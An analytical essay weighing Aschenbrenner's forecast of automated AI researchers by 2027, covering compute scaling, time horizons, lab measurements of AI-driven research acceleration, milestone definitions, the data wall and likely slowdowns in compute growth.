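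AI researchers also vary widely in ability. In the Redwood Research post on gains per OOM, Greenblatt guesses that the median employee of an AI company is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the wider field, and the best few are about 4.5 above it. At his rate of 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, AI would need 2.5 OOMs to go from matching the median employee to matching the best few. At 0.7, the low end of what his exam comparison supports, it would need 4.3, which is most of Aschenbrenner's second jump. AI could therefore match an ordinary employee by the forecast date but take years longer to match the researchers whose ideas matter most.

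Time horizons do not settle the question either. METR (2026) points out that all of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. It asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the project with no help. Because none of its tasks involves interacting with a person, METR concludes that there is no right answer, which means that no particular time horizon corresponds to an automated researcher.

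Time horizons already provide a partial test. By that measure, models completed a second jump as large as the first around May 2026, and their horizons have since more than tripled, but the leading labs still employ human researchers and rely on them. Automating a researcher may take more than one jump beyond GPT-4, or horizons measured on tidy software tasks may exaggerate how far models have come. The second jump is also unfinished by Aschenbrenner's own measure, effective compute, which has probably grown by a little over 3 of the 5 OOMs he forecast.

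### Reasons to think it is within reach

The best general argument is that models have often crossed the range of human ability quickly once they entered it. On the bar exam, they did so in less than a year, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 2024, Aschenbrenner named GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, as one of the hardest tests left. PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80% and the best model about 60%. Scientists from other fields barely beat random guessing, even with half an hour and access to Google. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two, and OpenAI's o1 reached the experts' level later that year. If the gap between a novice and an expert is small compared with the improvement from one model to the next, a forecaster doesn't need to know exactly how much ability AI research requires.

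Exams mostly test knowledge that is already written down, so results in mathematics are better evidence about research. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a November 2026 article in Understanding AI. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest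 total weight that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify. Designing algorithms resembles part of what AI researchers do, so at least some of the creative work in AI research is now within reach of models.

In both cases, though, the problem was famous and a correct answer was easy to recognise. An AI researcher has to decide which problems are worth a month of work and often cannot tell for a long time whether the choice was good.

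In 2024, agency looked like the most speculative part of the forecast. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes into the job, who has not read the company's documents or met the team. He listed three things it would need to become a colleague, which were enough context to learn the job, the ability to think for much longer, and the ability to use a computer. He suspected the base model might not need to be much better than GPT-4. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a company where much of this has happened. Its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. OpenAI says that in September it met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

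### Practice that nobody wrote down

People learn research mostly by doing it, and little of that practice ends up in text. Aschenbrenner makes this point in a footnote to explain why GPT-4 could not work on long projects. The internet contains almost no records of someone's complete reasoning over a month of work, and published papers leave out most of the dead ends. A larger pretraining run on the same kind of text would therefore add many more examples of finished research but few of how people did it.

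The labs can now collect the missing records. When a researcher directs an agent through a week of experiments, the session log shows what they tried, what failed and what they did next. Anthropic has used sessions like these to test its models, so it evidently keeps them in a usable form. Developers also build practice tasks for skills that their models lack. These methods suit the daily work of research, such as fixing a broken experiment or interpreting a strange result, because a lab goes through thousands of such episodes.

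This answer is weaker for the largest decisions. A lab completes only a few big training runs a year, so even perfect records would contain few examples of someone choosing what goes into one, and it takes months to find out whether each choice was right.

### Learning from too few examples

A related objection is that models need far more examples than people do. Aschenbrenner assumes that people think at 100 tokens a minute, which amounts to about 480 million tokens over a 40-year career of 40-hour weeks. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, about 30,000 times as many. Researchers keep meeting situations with few precedents, so a system that needs thousands of examples of each may always be best at problems people have already worked on.

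Aschenbrenner thought this inefficiency came from how developers train models and was not a permanent limit. A model in pretraining goes through a maths textbook as though skimming it, whereas a student reads a few pages, thinks them over, discusses them, and tries exercises until one works. He expected synthetic data and reinforcement learning to let models learn more as the student does. He compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated human games and then became stronger than any person by playing against itself.

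Models can also learn efficiently from text they are given. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and a grammar in its context. It did about as well as a person learning from the same materials. But the model did not keep the skill, whereas a human researcher accumulates experience over years. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that developers had no good way to make this kind of learning last.

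Sample efficiency may matter less to a lab than to a single scientist, because a lab can run thousands of copies of a model and train the next version on what all of them learned. If one copy needs a hundred attempts to learn what a person learns in one, the lab can often run all hundred. More copies cannot make up for slow learning when each attempt is an expensive experiment, and the work on scale-dependent methods found that some improvements show their value only in large runs.

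### Judgement that is hard to score

Reinforcement learning needs a score. Software can score a program or a proof, but not the choice of a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. METR asked models to design evaluations, which they did badly. In its November tests, it also had them score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Epoch AI found a similar divide when it checked whether AI progress had recently accelerated. Progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found no speed-up on a fourth measure, which tests machine-learning problems without outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data.

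Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at a difficult point in a real research session. A model from November 2025 succeeded 51% of the time, and one from April 2026 succeeded 64%. This substantial improvement in five months suggests that judgement can improve even without a perfect measure of it to train on.

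However, the test is biased in Claude's favor. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that the sessions came from just before a researcher took a wrong turn, and that Claude succeeded by picking something better. A score of 50% therefore does not mean Claude equals the researcher, who might also improve on the original mistake if asked again with fresh eyes. The test also does not measure how often Claude would have made mistakes where the researcher chose well. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

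A more radical reply is that AI researchers might not need good judgement, because a lab that can try a thousand ideas using little compute can find the good ones without knowing in advance which they are. This works for ideas that a small experiment can test. When ideas need larger experiments, the lab runs out of chips long before it runs out of ideas, and choosing well becomes more valuable as AI makes ideas and code easier to produce. Greenblatt observes that the best research scientists at an AI company make much better use of experimental compute than the median one does. Lack of judgement would therefore probably hold back an otherwise capable AI researcher for longer than lack of any other skill.

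### Uneven ability

A job with several steps is most likely to fail at the one the agent does worst. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how agents perform inside the company and where they remain uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports some of the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). Averaging the two success rates gives 52%, which would overstate how close the agent is to doing the job alone.

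Human researchers also have uneven skills, and teams divide the work to suit them. Greenblatt expects that by the time AI systems compete with top experts overall, they will be far better than any person at some parts of the job. An agent that can run fifty experiments overnight may not need to be as clever about each one as a human researcher. Developers also give weak spots attention because they know that fixing one can make every other ability more useful.

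An agent's strength at one step of research can offset only some weaknesses at other steps. Extra experiments can compensate for a mediocre guess about a learning rate, but not for failing to notice that an experiment measures the wrong thing. People now make up for the agents' weak steps, so the agents' success in today's labs does not show what they would achieve alone.

### What Anthropic and METR measured

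Anthropic has published the most direct estimate of how much research its models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. It measures who was mainly responsible for getting the work done, not who decided it was worth doing.

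The figure in Anthropic's data rose from 1% to 26% in six months. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from this data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and to something near full automation by the end of that year. The timing depends heavily on the shape of the curve, though several shapes end up in a similar place. A straight line through the two published figures passes 50% in February 2027 and reaches about 93% by the end of the year, while an S-shaped curve through the same figures passes 90% as early as February. Both assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was, but companies tend to delegate the easiest work first.

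METR instead measured whether research had become faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace of progress. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other labs. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't judge it.

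Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace implies about the researchers. Better methods are only one source of growth in effective compute. With Aschenbrenner's rates, compute and efficiency each supply 0.5 OOMs a year. To double the total to 2 OOMs while compute still supplies 0.5, efficiency has to supply 1.5, three times as much as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of discovery follows a simple formula:

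**Pace of discovery = constant × √(research labour × experimental compute)**

With the same experimental compute, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, allowing for some uncertainty, estimates four to nine times. New methods also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Employees informally put the multiplier at about twelve.

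Squaring makes this result very sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation would give a labour multiplier of about 3, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives multipliers from 1.4 to 23. The employees' figure gives some support to the higher estimates, but people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without a tool.

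Even a real tenfold speedup would not mean that AI could do a researcher's whole job. Suppose agents did nine-tenths of a researcher's former work instantly and the researcher did the rest at the old speed. Research would go ten times faster, but it would stop without the researcher. Whether the agents met Aschenbrenner's definition would depend on what the remaining tenth consisted of, and choosing problems is an obvious candidate.

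In METR's tests of public models, Kinniment and colleagues found that the models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

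### Other labs and other kinds of work

The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. According to Udinmwen, its agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That is nearly half, so the research tasks they complete half the time probably take a few hours, well short of METR's 27 hours for the best public models. This is also hard to reconcile with an intern that can do tasks lasting days, unless the intern succeeds at them only occasionally. The agents are plainly valuable to OpenAI, since its heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. But in September the company said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

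Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, an article in The News International. The lab may have changed quickly in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting useful help that was too small to show up in the index. The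 October findings deserve more weight because they rest on measurements, but they are older.

If Anthropic is ahead, these accounts are compatible. Aschenbrenner's forecast needs only one lab to build an automated researcher. But the inference from OOMs would be easier to trust if labs with similar compute had seen similar effects.

Outside AI research, the Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients have paid for, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index is the best sign that agency is improving outside coding, because it tests complete pieces of work, including the tedious parts that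 benchmarks leave out, and because developers have fewer ways to check the results automatically.

But Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on almost three projects in five. Freelance projects also come with a brief from a client who knows what the result should look like, so even a score of 100% would not show that a model could decide what to investigate. The index is a better measure of progress towards Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" than towards his AI researcher.

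### What would count as meeting the forecast

People in the field use several milestones for automated research, and they differ enough that some could be years apart.

| Milestone | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction | OpenAI says it met this in September |
| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | Progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation | Anthropic said in early November that it might be imminent; Cotra thinks it has happened |
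| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | OpenAI aims for March 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Not met; they expect it in 2027 |
| Full automation (Greenblatt) | Removing all but 5 or 10 people would slow progress by less than 5% | Not met |
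| Aschenbrenner's AGI | Fully does the work of an AI researcher or engineer | Not met |

Lifland and colleagues compare AI systems working alone with people working alone, so a company could reach their milestone while its people were still useful. Greenblatt's milestone requires people to have become almost unnecessary. Aschenbrenner's definition concerns a single job, so it should be somewhat easier to meet than Greenblatt's. A fair test would be to give an AI system an ordinary researcher's position for six months, with the same compute, colleagues and amount of attention from a manager, and ask whether the lab would rather have had the person. The system would have to propose some of its own projects and abandon the bad ones, as researchers do, but it would not have to outdo the company's best scientist.

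By that standard, Aschenbrenner's date looks about as likely to be right as wrong. AI systems already do a large and fast-rising share of the work at one leading lab, and the remaining objections concern skills that are improving. A forecaster who dismissed 2027 in 2024 because models could not work independently was mistaken about the main obstacle. But only 13 months are left, nobody has shown that a model can choose research problems well, and OpenAI's own target falls three months after the deadline. It is much more likely that by the end of 2027 agents will do most of the research work in at least one lab while people still choose its direction, which would be an enormous change but not full automation.

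Expert opinion has moved towards Aschenbrenner's view, though on limited evidence. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland's co-authors, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR's report on Anthropic prompted the change. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the forecasts could change back.

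The most useful new evidence would be about the work people still do themselves. Anthropic could report what share of its research directions Claude proposed and how those projects turned out compared with the ones people chose. OpenAI could repeat its measurements on tasks that take weeks. If agents' success rates on such work stay low through the middle of 2027 while their scores on checkable tasks keep climbing, an automated researcher is probably more than one jump beyond GPT-4.

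## From orders of magnitude to dates

To turn a count of OOMs into a date, a forecaster divides the OOMs still needed by the OOMs added per year. Aschenbrenner's target is 5 OOMs above GPT-4. The table shows the results for the low, middle and high counts for December 2026. They assume that training compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, the current growth rate of new chip capacity, and that efficiency keeps growing at the rate used in each count.

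| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOMs since GPT-4 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Still needed to reach 5 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Growth per year | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Date of the second jump | Autumn 2031 | End of 2028 | Early 2027 |

The middle case ends a year later than Aschenbrenner forecast, and the other two end almost five years apart. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a case for short timelines updated in October 2026, also arrives at 2028. It forecasts a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute (5.5 OOMs) around then. About 3 of those OOMs would come from a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP costing about $6 billion.

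These are dates for automated researchers only if 5 OOMs is the right distance, which nobody knows. Aschenbrenner treats the distance as uncertain in an addendum to his first chapter.

### "This decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner used to be more sceptical of short timelines. It seemed arbitrary to single out one decade, and he thought that people who don't know what AGI requires should spread their probability over many. In the addendum to *Situational Awareness*, he explains that he changed his mind because he thinks the uncertainty should be over OOMs of effective compute, not years. He expects developers to add more than 10 OOMs this decade and then face "a slow slog", so he puts most of the probability in the years of fast growth. He accepts that people can disagree about the median date, but he thinks the most likely single year is late in this decade. If AGI has not arrived within five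 to ten years, he thinks it may be a long way off.

Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 10 more OOMs, with every value equally likely. Each OOM then carries a 10% chance of reaching AGI. If developers add 1 OOM a year, the chance is 10% a year and totals 60% after six years. If growth then slows to 0.25 OOMs a year, the chance drops to 2.5% a year, and the remaining 40% is spread over 16 years. Spreading the whole chance evenly over the same 22 years would give 4.5% a year.

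Those are the chances as estimated at the start. A forecaster who reaches the seventh year without AGI has learned that it needs more than 6 OOMs, so all the probability now falls on the remaining 4. The chance of AGI in the next year is then 6% at the slow rate, about a quarter of the 25% it would have been at the fast rate. That is a large reduction, but 6% a year is still too high to call "bust".

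The result also depends on the even spread over 10 OOMs. The next table keeps the same speeds and changes only the spread.

| OOMs that AGI might need | Chance in the six fast years | Chance in the next six years |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 10, equally likely | 60% | 15% |
| Anything from 0 to 20, equally likely | 30% | 8% |
| Anything from 3 to 7, equally likely | 75% | 25% |
| Anything from 6 to 10, equally likely | 0% | 38% |
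| Bell curve centred on 7, standard deviation 3 | 36% | 20% |

Years when effective compute grows quickly get more of the probability, unless the forecaster has reason to think that the requirement lies beyond the range covered in those years. How much more is a matter of judgement. Cotra's Biological Anchors model combined six different estimates of the requirement into a distribution more than 20 OOMs wide, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Spreading probability evenly over such a wide range is also hard to justify. The top end might be the compute needed to rerun evolution, and a method that works with that much compute may be useless with a billionth of it.

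By December 2026, developers had probably used up 3.3 of the 10 OOMs in the first example. Spreading the probability evenly over the remaining OOMs would give each about 15%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would be about 13%. This calculation reflects only that AGI has not arrived yet. It leaves out evidence from inside the labs about how much of a researcher's work the models already do, which supports a considerably higher figure.

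### Whether compute is the right thing to count

An Open Philanthropy report on AI timelines treats the effort put into AI so far as a series of failed trials. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened:

**Chance of success in the next m trials, after n failures = m ÷ (n + m + 1)**

The trials can be years, researcher-years or amounts of compute, and the choice greatly affects the forecast. AI has been a research field for about 70 years. If each year is a trial, the chance of AGI in the next ten is 10 ÷ 81, or 12%. If each researcher-year is a trial instead, the same formula gives 97%. This assumes that cumulative research doubles every two years, roughly as the number of machine-learning papers has, and so grows 32-fold in a decade.

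Neither number is believable as it stands. Open Philanthropy adjusts the rule by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement, but concedes that the choice of comparisons is highly subjective. The exercise still shows that Aschenbrenner's argument works for any input, including researchers, that is growing unusually fast now and will slow down later, but fails if AGI depends on an idea that more spending would do little to speed up. 80,000 Hours estimates that advances as fundamental as deep learning or the Transformer happen about once a decade, which is too rarely to show whether spending speeds them up.

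### Why growth should slow

Aschenbrenner thinks the present growth in effective compute comes largely from gains that developers can make only once. Spending is the clearest case. He expects clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which is close to the most that companies and the economy can afford. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 116 years.

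Spending has not reached that limit yet. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One more OOM would take it to 14%. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five of the largest data-centre owners, including Microsoft and Amazon, would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth therefore needs outside money, though Epoch AI's study of Anthropic suggests financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

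Specialising chips for AI is another gain that runs out. Chipmakers moved AI from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, adapted those to Transformers and switched to less precise numbers. Much of the gain from lower precision is already gone. According to figures that 80,000 Hours takes from Epoch AI, specialised 16-bit circuits are about 10 times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit ones are about 12 times faster. For now, chips are improving faster than Moore's Law. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOMs a year.

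The limit of about nine months on useful training runs comes from a trade-off. A developer that starts a run early gets more chip time but commits itself to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that must end on a given day yields effective compute in proportion to:

**L × e^(−gL)**

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40. The best run length is therefore 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval for when runs reach that length is August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best length, to under five months at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year.

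### Building data centres and making chips

Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see what one generation of models earns before paying for the next, and that this wait grows with the size of the project.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
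| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at its 2025 pace, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI uses eight months at one point and considers four months plausible, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

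Data centres already under construction suggest a mild slowdown. Epoch AI's database of sites shows that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 0.5 OOMs a year. Epoch AI expected the largest site's capacity to grow by 0.35 OOMs a year from July 2026 to January 2028, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 3.7 million, when Meta's Hyperion site should be running.

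Chip supply may slow growth more. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once that share doubles, 80,000 Hours argues, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. From 2029 that might allow 20% more chips a year, each 30% better, so total compute would grow by a little over 50% a year, or 0.19 OOMs a year, about half the present rate. There is no clear sign of this slowdown yet. Epoch AI sees hints that growth in new capacity has weakened since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

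The forum poster whose figure served as the high case for 2026 has projected how large a training run developers could carry out in later years. The projections assume 8-bit arithmetic, three-month runs and a developer that commits a quarter to a third of its chips to the run.

| Year of model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-4 | Ideal amount of training data (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
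| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 | 160 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.0 | 900 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 | 1,800 trillion |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 3.7 | 2,000 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.0 | 3,000 trillion |

Growth falls from 0.6 OOMs a year before 2028 to 0.35 afterwards. The early figures may be too high, because the poster has since cut the estimate for Anthropic's next run by three-quarters. The later ones are conservative compared with Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which estimates that chip supply would allow a run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of the decade. The forum figure for 2030 is at the bottom of that range.

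These projections roughly support Aschenbrenner's claim of 10 OOMs this decade. Physical compute grows by 5.5 OOMs from GPT-3 in 2020 to the forum's 2030 model. Ten years of efficiency gains at Ho and colleagues' rate add 4.3, for a total of 9.8.

### The data wall

There may not be enough text for the last column of that table, a problem Aschenbrenner called the data wall. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens were already a large part of what he thought usable. Common Crawl held more than 100 trillion tokens, but removing duplicates left about 30 trillion. Public code came to only a few trillion.

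Other estimates of the stock are much larger. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, puts unfiltered Common Crawl at 240 trillion tokens. Epoch AI puts the whole indexed web at about 500 trillion words, or roughly 650 trillion tokens. It expects the indexed web to grow 50% by 2030, and thinks images, video and audio could triple the data available.

How far each stock would last follows from the formula for training compute. Developers scale parameters and tokens together, so the largest run that a stock can support grows with its square:

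**Largest run = 6 × tokens² ÷ tokens per parameter**

Llama 3.1 405B used about 40 tokens per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter, and *Slowdown After 2028* suggests about 240 for very sparse ones.

| Stock of text | Largest run at 40 tokens per parameter (FLOP) | Largest run at 240 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 240 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
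| 650 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

Depending on the stock and the design, the limit could have been anywhere from GPT-4's compute to that of a run developers might afford in 2029. Models have improved well past the lowest of these limits, so the worry that progress would stop there was wrong.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Making up to about five passes works almost as well as using new text, and five times the data supports a run 25 times larger, a gain of 1.4 OOMs. According to research Aschenbrenner cites, more repetition adds almost nothing after 16 passes. The forum poster assumes only 200 trillion tokens of unique data, so the 2031 model would need about four passes. It would also have to be four times larger than a model with unlimited data, which would make it expensive to run. On these assumptions, repetition postpones the data wall until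 the early 2030s, but each OOM of compute added before then improves the model less.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data have changed the data problem more. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keep the solutions that software confirms and train the next model on them. These solutions contain complete, correct reasoning, which is rare on web pages, and the improved model can then solve harder problems. 80,000 Hours concludes that this "largely solves the data bottleneck". That seems right for mathematics and programming. Where nobody can check answers quickly, 80,000 Hours says only that the method works "at least a bit".

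Making data this way also takes compute, whereas the text on the web was already there. 80,000 Hours says that reinforcement learning now takes up most of training compute. If Ord is roughly right about its poor returns, an OOM of reinforcement learning will improve models less than an OOM of pretraining did when text was plentiful. Aschenbrenner was right that the labs would get past the data wall, but a forecaster can't assume that the OOMs beyond it will add as much capability as the earlier ones did.

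### How the slowdown could come early, late or not at all

People have predicted the slowdown too early before. An earlier report from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Andrew Lohn works, argued that AI research would have to rely less on increasing compute, and expected better chips and algorithms to make up only some of the loss. Spending then rose much further. It could rise again if AI earns enough. 80,000 Hours puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $100 billion a year, more than tripling annually. With trillions in revenue, companies could pay two or three times as much for electricity and finance many more chip factories. A war over Taiwan, a recession or an agreement to slow down would instead hold spending back.

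The timing of a slowdown in compute growth matters less for milestones that models are about to reach. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues found that slower compute growth would delay month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. The harder milestone comes later, so more of the wait falls in the slow period. But they assumed that time horizons double every seven months. At METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month by about September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. At 80% reliability, 80,000 Hours puts the current horizon at about three hours and expects month-long tasks in 2028, just as compute growth starts to slow.

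Algorithmic progress may not slow along with spending. Aschenbrenner calls it the most uncertain part of his projection for the 2030s. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to their model:

**Efficiency growth = r × [(1 − a) × growth in experimental compute + a × growth in research labour]**

Here a is the weight on labour and r measures how well research effort turns into better methods. With r at 1 and a at 0.5, efficiency grows by 0.45 OOMs a year if experimental compute grows by 0.7 and the workforce by 0.2. If compute growth falls to 0.2, efficiency growth also falls to 0.2. If AI systems then expand the effective workforce tenfold (1 OOM) a year, efficiency grows by 0.6, faster than before the slowdown.

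AI workers need chips too, so most of that expansion would have to come from models becoming more capable and needing less compute to run. The weight on labour, a, matters even more. If it is close to zero, as in the main version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, extra researchers of any kind hardly help. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, instead finds a good chance that a shortage of compute would not stop AI-driven research from accelerating.

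80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, 30% that it comes later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a long wait. It says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can do enough research before the growth in chips slows. If it can, the slow years in Aschenbrenner's argument may never come. Otherwise, the yearly chance of AGI probably starts to fall around 2030.
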